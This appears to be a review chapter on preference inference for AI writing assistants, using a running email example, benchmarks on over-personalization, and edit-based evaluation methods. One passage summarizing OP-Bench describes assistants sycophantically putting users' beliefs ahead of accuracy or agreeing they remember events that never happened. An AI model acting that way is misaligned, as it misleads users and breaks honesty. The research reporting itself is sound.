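An assistant can also work out in advance how much it is likely to learn from a question or a draft. The usual measure of uncertainty is the bit. With two explanations, the uncertainty is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The assistant's uncertainty is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when it is certain. The expected information from a piece of evidence is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after seeing the evidence.

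Suppose p is 0.5 and the assistant gives Mara a long draft for her friend. As before, she will cut it with probability 0.8 if she wants all her text short, and with probability 0.1 if she wants only text for her manager short.

| What Mara does | Probability | p afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the draft | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 bits |
| Leaves it alone | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.68 bits |

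An average of 0.60 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the assistant expects to learn about 0.40 bits. Another long email to her manager would teach it nothing, because both explanations predict the same edit.

Asking Mara directly would give the assistant one full bit of information if her answer were always right, but only 0.53 bits if it were wrong one time in ten. Those 0.53 bits are not much more than the assistant would learn by watching what she does with the draft.

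A more informative question isn't always more useful. The assistant is equally uncertain at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 (0.72 bits). But a perfect answer would reduce Mara's expected loss by 0.4 at p = 0.2 and by 0.8 at p = 0.8, so a question that itself adds a loss of 0.5 is worthwhile only in the second case. REVOIR outperformed a method that chose questions by expected information, which is consistent with this.

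### Asking about options the user would not choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* uses expected information to choose questions about rewards. In its main example, Alice is setting up an agent to buy flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight available, a $7 nonstop one. None of the agent's mistakes involved an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the agent buys one next time.

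Ordinary inverse reward design would treat her reward as evidence that the $7 flight was the best available. But that doesn't show whether she would choose a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would make the agent buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't buy either if the $7 flight were available, but choosing the second reward reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

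The method scores each possible question, or query, as follows:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The first term is larger for questions whose answers are harder to predict. Subtracting the second removes noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew what Alice wanted. For Mara's response to the long draft, the formula gives 0.99 − 0.60, or about 0.40 bits, as before.

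The researchers designed two kinds of query. A discrete query gives the designer a short list of complete rewards to choose from. The program builds the list one reward at a time, adding whichever raises the expected information most. A feature query fixes most of the weights and lets the designer set one or a few of the others, for instance with sliders. The designer then doesn't have to compare two rewards that differ in many ways at once.

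They tested both kinds on a flight-buying task with 20 features per flight and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. In each experiment, they used 20 queries and then measured how well the agent did in 100 new environments. A large list of rewards was more informative at first, but small, randomly chosen lists led to better performance than repeated ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries. Choosing the queries by expected information improved the results considerably. Building the list one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

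In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, while the queries involved only simple weighted sums. The agent could still learn the true reward if it considered rewards that depended on such feature combinations. If it considered only weighted sums, it became confident but performed badly in new environments.

Simulated people answered all these queries, so we don't know how accurately real designers would answer them. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn about a feature absent from training, such as lava.

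Mara's assistant could use the same idea to separate brevity from bullets. If it showed her a short bulleted draft and a long one in paragraphs, she would probably pick the first regardless of which feature she liked, and the assistant would learn nothing. A better pair would be a long bulleted draft and a short one in paragraphs. With the earlier observation model and β at 2, her choice would yield about 0.47 bits of information. However, she might not want either draft, and she would have to read both before getting something she could send.

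### Kinds of over-personalization

Over-personalization means using a stored preference when the context calls for leaving it out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three types. Irrelevance is bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. Sycophancy is the assistant putting the user's beliefs or values ahead of accuracy, or agreeing that it remembers something that never happened. Repetition is giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the assistant keeps using the same memories.

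In one test, six language models answered 1,700 questions without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38.0 and 77.6 with it. The memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing was relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Some drop is unsurprising, though, since a model without memories can't misuse them.

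Better search would not be enough, because some questions only appear to concern the user's interests. For these, one system retrieved memories that were on average around 80% similar to the question, and using them still made the answers worse. Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. Some improved the over-personalization score by up to 20.0% but often lowered performance on a separate memory test, by up to 8.5%. The others kept performance on that test stable but improved the over-personalization score by at most 6.7%.

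Repetition means something different for writing style. If Mara wants every email to be brief, a series of brief emails is a success.

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, use a finer classification with nine types of error. Three are ways of neglecting a preference that applies: leaving it out entirely, leaving part of it out, or contradicting it. The other six are easy to imagine in Mara's emails:

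| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant use | Mara asks for a client's time zone, and the reply mentions her taste for brevity |
| Scope leakage | Her friend gets the bullets she uses for her manager |
| Unsupported inference | She cut one paragraph, so the assistant assumes she dislikes background detail |
| Outdated use | She has started writing longer reports, but the drafts stay short |
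| Too much weight | A mild taste for brevity leads the assistant to leave out a required notice |
| Too little weight | The draft acknowledges a strict word limit and then exceeds it |

Scope leakage is a wrong-scope error. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user who rents out a holiday home has a strict no-refunds policy for her guests. She later asks whether to check a restaurant's cancellation policy for a family dinner, and the assistant brings up her no-refunds policy. Unsupported inference can include wrong-feature errors. For example, an assistant plans a cheap children's party because the user once skipped an expensive trip, although she has just said money is no concern.

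Liu and colleagues tested how well people and language models could judge, from a conversation and a reply, whether the reply used the user's history properly. Two human annotators caught an average of 94.4% of the cases where a reply neglected a preference, but only 56.3% of the cases of over-personalization. The language model that caught the most over-personalization found 70.0% of it, but also objected to 26.0% of the good replies, compared with 5.5% for the humans. These results are a reason for some caution about scores from a language-model judge, which Hu and colleagues used to measure irrelevance and sycophancy.

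Mara may overlook these errors too and leave them in, since a misplaced personal touch can seem thoughtful.

### What people want when a preference is uncertain

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied how people want an assistant to respond as the evidence for a preference changes. They called a preference established if the user had stated it and nothing had contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence had replaced it. Annotators read 500 conversations in five languages and picked the reply they preferred, with three annotators for each conversation.

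| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Says it is updating its view | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly wanted the assistant to act on an established preference. When the preference was uncertain, they were almost evenly divided among the two kinds of question and a set of options. For Mara's friend, the assistant could offer options by showing a short draft beside a long one.

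However, the annotators were choosing replies for somebody else's conversation and didn't have to answer the questions themselves, so the study can't show how many questions people would tolerate in their own work.

Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. They counted a reply as acceptable if its main strategy was one that people tended to choose in that situation. For an uncertain preference, the acceptable strategies were asking either of the two kinds of question or offering options.

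| State of the preference | Acceptable replies | Acceptable choices from four replies |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% |
| Revised | 47.9% | 83.5% |

In the last column, guessing would be right half the time. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply but often didn't write one. They were able to, because when told which suitable strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of cases. Without that instruction, they mainly acted on the stored preference in 59% of replies where it was uncertain and 52% where it was revised.

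Many of these replies also included a question or a set of options. A more lenient score, which counted any acceptable strategy in the reply, raised the result for uncertain preferences to 49.1%. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62% on the stricter score.

A preference inferred only from Mara's edits would rarely count as established under these definitions, because she has never stated it. Her assistant's situation is therefore closer to the case of uncertain preferences, where most replies were unsuitable.

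Prompting did little to help. Worked examples raised the acceptable share by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. Telling the models which preferences were established, uncertain or revised had almost no effect. Prompts often made the models hesitate more in general, not just when the evidence was weak.

Training worked better. In four smaller models, the researchers could read both the state of the preference and the upcoming strategy from the models' internal activity, but the two seemed almost unconnected. They added a training reward for matching the model's internal strategy to the one people had chosen for that state. Across all three states, the share of replies that used an acceptable strategy rose from 48.0% before training to 55.5% with the best standard method and 65.5% with the added reward.

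### Why models use preferences they have rejected

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, examined why models fail to hold back. Each test gave a model a request and several stored preferences, only some of which suited the request. In one set of tests, Gemma-4-31B-it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them. When it wrote a reply, the same kind of preferences leaked in heavily, with an average leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 (least) to 10.

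The researchers considered that a model could fail by losing track of which preferences apply, making the wrong decision, or making the right decision and then ignoring it. They could still read the correct labels from the models' internal activity during writing, so the information was still present. When they asked for labels and a reply in the same prompt, the models made wrong decisions and followed them more often than they made right decisions and ignored them in eleven of twelve comparisons. Models trained to reason at length had the same problem.

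To find out what had happened to the decisions, Jang and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a poor judgement. One is low sensitivity, meaning that the judge can't tell the cases apart. The other is bias, a general tendency towards one answer. They gave each decision a score:

score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

A score above zero means the model leans towards applying the preference. Sensitivity is measured by how often a preference that belongs scores higher than one that doesn't, and the change in bias by how far the average scores of both groups moved together.

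Suppose Mara's assistant is deciding whether to apply two stored preferences to an email to her friend. "Sign off with my first name" suits the email, but "use bullet points" does not.

| Prompt | First-name sign-off | Bullet points | What the assistant applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide only | +2 | −1 | The sign-off |
| Decide, then write the email | +5 | +2 | Both |
| The same, after subtracting 3 | +2 | −1 | The sign-off |

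The gap between the scores is 3 in every row, so the assistant can tell the preferences apart equally well. But the instruction to write has raised both scores, and bullets now pass the cut-off.

Jang and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested. The instruction to write a reply raised the scores even before the model had written any of it. An instruction to add a fixed phrase, "Task completed.", had no comparable effect, so the extra step alone did not cause the increase. Changes in sensitivity were nearly always small enough to be due to chance.

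They then estimated the average shift for each model from a separate set of examples and subtracted that average from every score before the model decided. They also tried having the model decide in a separate call, then inserting its decisions into the writing prompt. The table shows the set of tests in which Gemma had rejected 99% correctly.

| Model | Rise in score when asked to write | Out-of-place preferences rejected, before and after subtraction | Leakage when only writing | Leakage after a separate decision |
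|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 | 15% → 71% | 9.33 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2.4 | 62% → 85% | 9.04 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.3 | 80% → 92% | 9.51 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 5.2 | 86% → 95% | 9.44 | 1.06 |

Subtracting the number greatly improved the decisions here, but the gain in the finished replies could be small. In another set of tests with stated preferences, it reduced leakage by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for Gemma. A separate decision is also simpler for developers to add because it doesn't require access to the model's internal scores.

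Neither remedy accounts for how bad each mistake is. A cut-off of zero is right only if wrongly applying a preference is as bad as wrongly leaving it out. For Mara, wrongly applying brevity is twice as bad as wrongly leaving it out (4 versus 2), so the assistant should apply it only when it is at least two-thirds sure. That corresponds to a score of about 0.7 if the model's probabilities are accurate. The assistant would also need a second cut-off to decide when to ask.

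### Tests that supply the preference

Most of these tests give the model the preference, or a conversation in which the user reveals it, and then check how the model uses it. They don't test whether the model can infer the preference from edits. An assistant could get a perfect score by applying the preference "bullet points" only for Mara's manager, even though Mara only wanted brevity.

A separate decision may help less when the model has to infer the preference first. In Jang and colleagues' tests where earlier conversation only implied the preferences, it lowered leakage by only about 1 to 2 points compared with writing directly, far less than in the table above. An email assistant would have even less evidence, because edits don't come with a conversation about what the user wants.

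*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing inference. The researchers started from more than a million social-media interactions, such as likes, saves and skipped posts, based on real users' behaviour. Models had to infer preferences from these interactions and also know when to leave them out. The researchers describe an "over-personalization tax", meaning that a model that gets better at using personal context may also become more likely to overuse it. The effect of adding memory on over-personalization varied between models and was sometimes opposite.

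Skipped posts made up nearly 63.8% of the interactions, and they are as ambiguous as unedited drafts, because a person may skip a post out of dislike, distraction or hurry. Jiang and colleagues therefore never inferred a preference from one skip. They gave each supporting action 1 point if it was explicit, such as a like, and 0.5 if it was implicit. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed only 3. If Mara's edits counted as explicit evidence, three of them would support no more than a short-term interest.

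But like PROSE's consistency check, a points total can't separate causes that always occur together. The benchmark also has no independent record of what its users wanted. A language model inferred the preferences used as the right answers, so on many tasks a high score partly reflects agreement with that model. The recommendation tasks avoid this problem by checking which posts the user later engaged with.

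### Questions or silent inference

Asking about a lasting preference can improve many emails, but the single-email calculation counts the benefit to only one. Suppose p is 0.18 and Mara will write to two friends. The costs are the same as before, her answers are reliable, and the assistant also learns from whether she cuts the first email.

| Plan | Expected cost over both emails | Chance of interrupting her |
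|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.73 | 0% |
| Ask before the first email | 0.50 | 100% |
| Ask before the second email, only if she cut the first | 0.55 | 23% |

Asking at the start is now the best plan, but waiting is nearly as good and usually avoids the question. Waiting would also let the assistant ask about a particular edit while Mara still remembers it. But it depends on her noticing what is wrong with the first draft, and it would be a poor choice for an email in which a mistake would be serious.

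Current models may ask too little. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models that could ask a simulated user up to five questions before solving a problem and explaining the answer. They asked about 1.5 on average. In 29.0% of the 210 combinations of model and task, their answers suited the user worse than generic answers did. Answers tended to suit the user better when models asked more questions (a correlation of 0.445), but this doesn't show that the extra questions caused the improvement. When the researchers set the number of questions, asking more made answers suit the user better on social reasoning problems but worse on mathematics and science problems. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions.

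*Vision* (2026) suggests that the assistant ask about the general preference if it doesn't know it, and about the present situation if it knows the preference but not whether it applies. Mara's assistant could ask "Do you like all your emails short?" in the first case and "Is this just a quick note?" in the second. Users could also limit the number of questions or name times when they don't want any.

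*Vision* also points out that a user may have no fixed preference between two options. If Mara would be happy to send her friend either draft, even a quick question would waste her time.

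## Testing whether an inferred preference is right

An assistant that rarely asks questions needs another way to check whether its stored preferences are right. The easiest measure is how much the user edits. If Mara changed 110 words of an early draft and only 10 of the latest one, the drafts probably suit her better, but the assistant may still be wrong about why she edited.

### Why less editing is not proof

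A wrong rule can work for every email Mara happens to write. For example, "use bullet points" may work as long as she writes only to her manager. The simulated robots that passed held-out tests but then failed in use had a similar problem.

She may also accept drafts that don't suit her. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs giving their political opinions. A language model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, and the writers had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. They changed the model's version only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor.

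Some of this was real approval, since writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. But the model's paragraphs made them seem more extreme to readers, which most writers said they didn't want. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such effects didn't reliably change how often they edited. Political paragraphs written for a study differ from work email, but the results are another reason to treat an unedited draft as weak evidence of what a user prefers.

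Editing doesn't always remove the assistant's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, some alone and some by editing a model's draft. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by a computer measure they were still closer to the model's style than to what the person had written alone. The participants judged the two kinds of text equally representative of themselves. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the measure may have picked up features they didn't care about.

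Interviews suggest why people settle for a draft. Some participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted suggestions simply because they didn't contradict what the participants had planned to write. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people were often unhappy with the first draft but made only small changes, and they still felt the finished text was theirs.

Finally, the drafts may have improved in ways that anyone would like. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four language models without knowing which was which. They had rated responses from other models two years earlier. A model trained to adapt to each person's own ratings did better than a generic model, but only slightly better than one trained on everyone's combined ratings. An evaluator should therefore compare Mara's personalized drafts with both the assistant's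 original drafts and drafts based on what most people want.

### The audit of PRELUDE

Gao and colleagues used total edit distance as PRELUDE's main score, assuming that an assistant with the right preference will need the fewest edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested that assumption in their experiment with more and less accurate preferences.

For each type of document, the researchers formed every possible subset of the simulated user's true preferences. For example, the user wants encyclopedia summaries to be brief, with bullet points and parallel structure. These three preferences give eight subsets, ranging from none of them to all three. The researchers had an assistant do the task five times with each subset, then calculated how closely the quality of the preferences matched the quality of the writing. They did the same for PLUME.

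They measured the quality of the preferences by accuracy and similarity. Accuracy, PRELUDE's own measure, is whether a description matches the right type of document best. Similarity is a language model's rating of how alike the given and true preferences are. They also compared edit distance with the part-by-part score used for PROSE's results, in which a language model rates how well a text follows each true preference.

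| Measures compared | PRELUDE | PLUME |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance and accuracy | −0.43 | 0.01 |
| Edit distance and similarity | −0.39 | −0.11 |
| Part-by-part score and accuracy | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Part-by-part score and similarity | 0.42 | 0.73 |

More accurately inferred preferences should lead to less editing, so a perfect correlation between accuracy and edit distance would be −1. A correlation of −0.43 means that accuracy accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in edit distance. For PRELUDE's emails alone, the correlation was only −0.26. In PLUME, where the assistant and the user write separate texts, edit distance was almost no use for judging accuracy.

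Edit distance is only part of the problem. The accuracy measure can give a full score to a description that contains only half of the right preferences. PRELUDE's preferences also overlap, since four of the five sets for summaries include "short", "brief" or "concise". Other preferences, such as "clear" and "skillful foreshadowing", made little difference to the text.

The two measures could even give opposite results. In a run of PRELUDE's email task with the type of document known, emails from an assistant with no preferences needed about 48 tokens of editing each. Emails from one version of CIPHER needed only 12, but its accuracy was 3%, compared with 25% for a blank description. Its accuracy was probably that low because the measure couldn't distinguish between the overlapping sets, rather than because the preferences were so bad. If so, neither number shows whether CIPHER had found the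 reasons for the edits.

### What PLUME measures

PLUME gives each simulated user four preferences that a language model would not follow by default, such as replacing "and" with an ampersand or writing in the style of old-timey radio. This leaves more room to detect learning. The part-by-part score runs from −2 (the text clearly contradicts the preferences) to 2 (it clearly shows them). On PRELUDE's emails, an assistant given no preferences scored 0.86, and one given the true preferences scored 1.57. On PLUME's emails, the scores were −0.91 and 1.95.

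Having the user and the assistant write separately keeps the assistant's mistakes out of the user's text and lets the assistant learn from tasks where its draft was already good enough.

The correlation of 0.73 makes the part-by-part score a much better guide than edit distance, but the score can miss wrong-feature errors. Suppose Mara's only preferences are that emails should be short and end with the request. A short bulleted email that ends with the request scores 2 on both, so its average is perfect. The unwanted rule about bullets doesn't lower the score because bullets aren't on the list of things to check.

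The audit couldn't reveal this gap because the assistants lacked some true preferences but never had false ones. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have trouble detecting irrelevant preferences. An evaluator could also count how often drafts include features the user never asked for, and compare that rate with the rate in drafts written without stored preferences.

GPT-4o played the user and also gave both the similarity ratings and the part-by-part scores, so the ratings and scores may agree partly because they came from the same judge. Human judgments offer some reassurance, since 16 people preferred texts written with PROSE and examples to CIPHER's texts 91.8% of the time, in line with the automatic scores.

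### Simulated users and 30 real people

The main aim of Gröner and Chiou in comparing past edits with written preferences was to test whether simulated users lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Besides a baseline that learned nothing, they used two methods:

- In-context learning put the user's last five drafts and edited versions in the prompt as examples.
- Rolling preferences kept a written list of the user's preferences. After each edit, a language model inferred new preferences and merged them into the list.

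In each run of the simulation, GPT-4o edited 20 summaries of Wikipedia articles for one of four audiences. There were three runs for each combination of audience and method. Each person edited ten summaries, for either children or busy managers. The main measure of success was BERTScore, which estimates how similar the draft and the edited version are in meaning.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
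| Effect of in-context learning | Better after one edit, then no further gain | No significant improvement (p = 0.311) |
| Effect of rolling preferences | Better after one edit, then no further gain | Improvement from first to last summary (p = 0.003) |
| Average length of edited texts for children | 157 tokens | 88 tokens |
| Variety of words in those texts (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Reading ease of those texts (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

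The improvement with rolling preferences may not be real, because everyone in that group seemed to be only cutting sentences. If someone cuts four sentences from the first summary and one from the last, the drafts will appear to have improved even if the person has only lost interest.

The way the group formed may also have favoured such people. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished, and then excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left 30. The exclusions fell most heavily on the rolling-preferences group, possibly because its extra step made the pages load more slowly. The researchers suspect that those who remained were less invested in the task. That group ended up with eight people, compared with nine in the baseline group and 13 in the in-context group.

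Excluding people who didn't edit the first summary assumes that it always needed editing, but some may have been satisfied with it. When the researchers put those 16 people back, rolling preferences was still the only method that improved. They report p = 0.002 for this larger group, but their test statistic implies a value nearer 0.02. The larger sample doesn't solve the problem of people who were only cutting text.

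The participants had rated each draft's suitability from 0 to 100 before editing it. These ratings correlated at 0.37 with BERTScore and −0.32 with edit distance, so edit distance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Using both text measures wouldn't help much, because they were strongly correlated with each other (−0.92 for people and −0.99 in the simulation).

GPT-4o, which simulated the users, also rewrote summaries that were already suitable unless the researchers first had it decide whether a summary needed editing. Its style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to learn. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method showed a benefit for real people, which contradicts their simulation results. But they tested only one simulating model and used simplified versions of both methods, and a sample this small could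 easily miss a modest benefit.

Larger studies have found similar differences between simulated and real users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their 530 participants from that person's profile. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the four models, but it predicted individual judgements much less accurately than each person's own consistency would allow. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. Throughout, the simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not always more realistic.

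One advantage of simulated users is that the evaluator knows what they want. Testing with the simulated user suggested earlier, who wants only brevity but always adds bullets, would show whether the assistant can credit the wrong cause. The evaluator still needs Mara's own edits to find out whether the assistant has made that error about her.

### A test with twelve drafts

The best test drafts are ones that Mara would edit differently depending on which explanation is right. Before she sees them, the evaluator should write down each explanation and the results that would count against it.

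One rival explanation to the rule "Mara likes bullets" is that she likes brevity and doesn't care about the layout. Another is that she wants bullets for her manager and paragraphs for everyone else.

The evaluator chooses twelve emails that Mara needs to send to people other than her manager, four each to clients, colleagues and friends. Some should be of kinds that the rule wasn't inferred from, such as an invitation or an apology for a late reply. The evaluator writes two versions of each email, one in bullets and one in paragraphs, with the same facts and warmth and about 90 words each. Mara gets one version of each email as her draft, chosen at random with the restriction that each group of readers has two drafts in bullets and two in paragraphs.

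Both versions are equally short, so a preference for brevity gives her no reason to change the layout. Lai and colleagues also separated features by design in their study of when people want help with email. They wrote 16 scenarios covering every combination of four features, so urgent emails were no harder to write than others.

A button that switches between the two layouts would help. Turning bullets into connected sentences usually takes more work than the reverse, so without the button Mara might leave in bullets she didn't want. The evaluator then counts changes in both directions.

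| What Mara wants | Plain drafts changed to bullets | Bulleted drafts changed to paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets in all her emails | Many | Few |
| Brevity, in either layout | Few | Few |
| Bullets for her manager, paragraphs for others | Few | Many |

Three changes in six drafts is a reasonable cut-off between "few" and "many". If Mara changes a layout she is happy with one time in ten, perhaps because an email has an unusual subject, the chance of two or more such changes in six drafts is 11%, but the chance of three or more is only 1.6%.

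| Plain drafts changed to bullets | Bulleted drafts changed to paragraphs | Result for "Mara likes bullets" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3 to 6 | Rejected for these readers |
| 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | Rejected as a general rule, since her choice depends on something else |
| 3 to 6 | 0 to 2 | Not rejected, and both rivals become unlikely |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Left open |

Suppose an assistant infers that Mara wants bullets in emails to certain readers. If she then changes one plain draft to bullets and four bulleted drafts to paragraphs, the assistant should stop using that rule. If she changes five plain drafts to bullets and leaves the bulleted ones alone, the assistant can keep the rule, but the readers may not be the reason for her edits. She may be following a company template that applies to all her emails.

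The last row is open because Mara may not mind the layout or may not have bothered to change it. Suppose she likes bullets. If she usually changes half of the layouts she dislikes, the chance that she leaves all six plain drafts alone is 1.6%. If she changes only a quarter, close to the editing rate that Röttger and colleagues found, the chance is 18%. So six unchanged plain drafts are strong evidence against the rule only if Mara is a fairly careful editor.

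The evaluator can check whether the user edits carefully by adding something she has said she dislikes, such as a particular sign-off, to each draft. If she often leaves it in, she isn't editing carefully enough for unchanged layouts to be good evidence of her preferences. If she always removes it, the evaluator can have somewhat more confidence in that evidence, though a sign-off is easier to notice than a slightly wrong layout.

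The test would be useless if all the drafts had bullets. Mara might leave six out of six alone, as the rule predicts, but the probability of that is 53% whether she likes bullets or doesn't mind either layout.

The test can also show that the rule is wrong without showing what should replace it. A few short drafts to Mara's manager, written without bullets, would help. If Mara leaves them alone, she probably wanted brevity, and if she adds bullets, the rule may be right for her manager. To test brevity itself, the evaluator would keep the layout fixed and vary the length.

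Twelve emails are enough to detect a strong preference, but not to describe Mara's taste for each kind of reader, since each kind gets only two drafts in each layout. She may also edit more carefully if she knows that someone is counting. Because about half the drafts may be in a layout she dislikes, the evaluator should leave out condolence notes and anything else that would do harm if she sent it unread.

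### Showing users the inferred rule

Asking Mara whether the rule is right would be much quicker, and it catches some errors that are hard to find from edits. If the assistant tells her "You like bullet points", she can reply that her firm's template requires them.

People often agree with what a model infers about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants judged that 77.2% of the inferences a language model had drawn from their past conversations were accurate. But of the 166 they considered accurate, they rated 23 as not very useful for the system to know. Mara might likewise agree that she is often in a hurry and still not want the assistant to write as if she were.

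A user's agreement with an inferred preference is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses from a language model and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, people were shown the response they had rejected when asked to explain, without being told of the swap. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, though it contained factual errors.

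These people were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and they could no longer see the two responses side by side. Mara knows her own emails and has more reason to care. Still, the study shows how easily people can justify a preference that someone else attributes to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people could prefer one description of their taste in movies over another even when it predicted their choices no better.

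Some users may be worse than others at judging their own reasons for wanting help. Lai and colleagues compared rankings of people's stated and actual reasons. The two rankings were negatively correlated among people who were uncomfortable with AI (−0.55) and almost uncorrelated among those who were comfortable with it (0.09).

A rejection is usually more informative than an approval. Suppose the assistant thinks its rule has a 50% chance of being right. Mara would approve a correct rule 95% of the time, but she would also approve a plausible wrong one 60% of the time. Her approval would raise the probability only to 61%, while a rejection would lower it to 11%. The assistant should therefore drop a rule she rejects, but keep testing one she approves.

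The assistant can make Mara's approval more useful by telling her where a rule came from and asking about a case where it could be wrong. Instead of "You like bullet points", which is easy to agree to quickly, it could say, "You added bullets in three emails to your manager. Should I use them for clients too?" Her answer would still be a prediction about her own behaviour, and the assistant can check it against what she does with the next email to a client.
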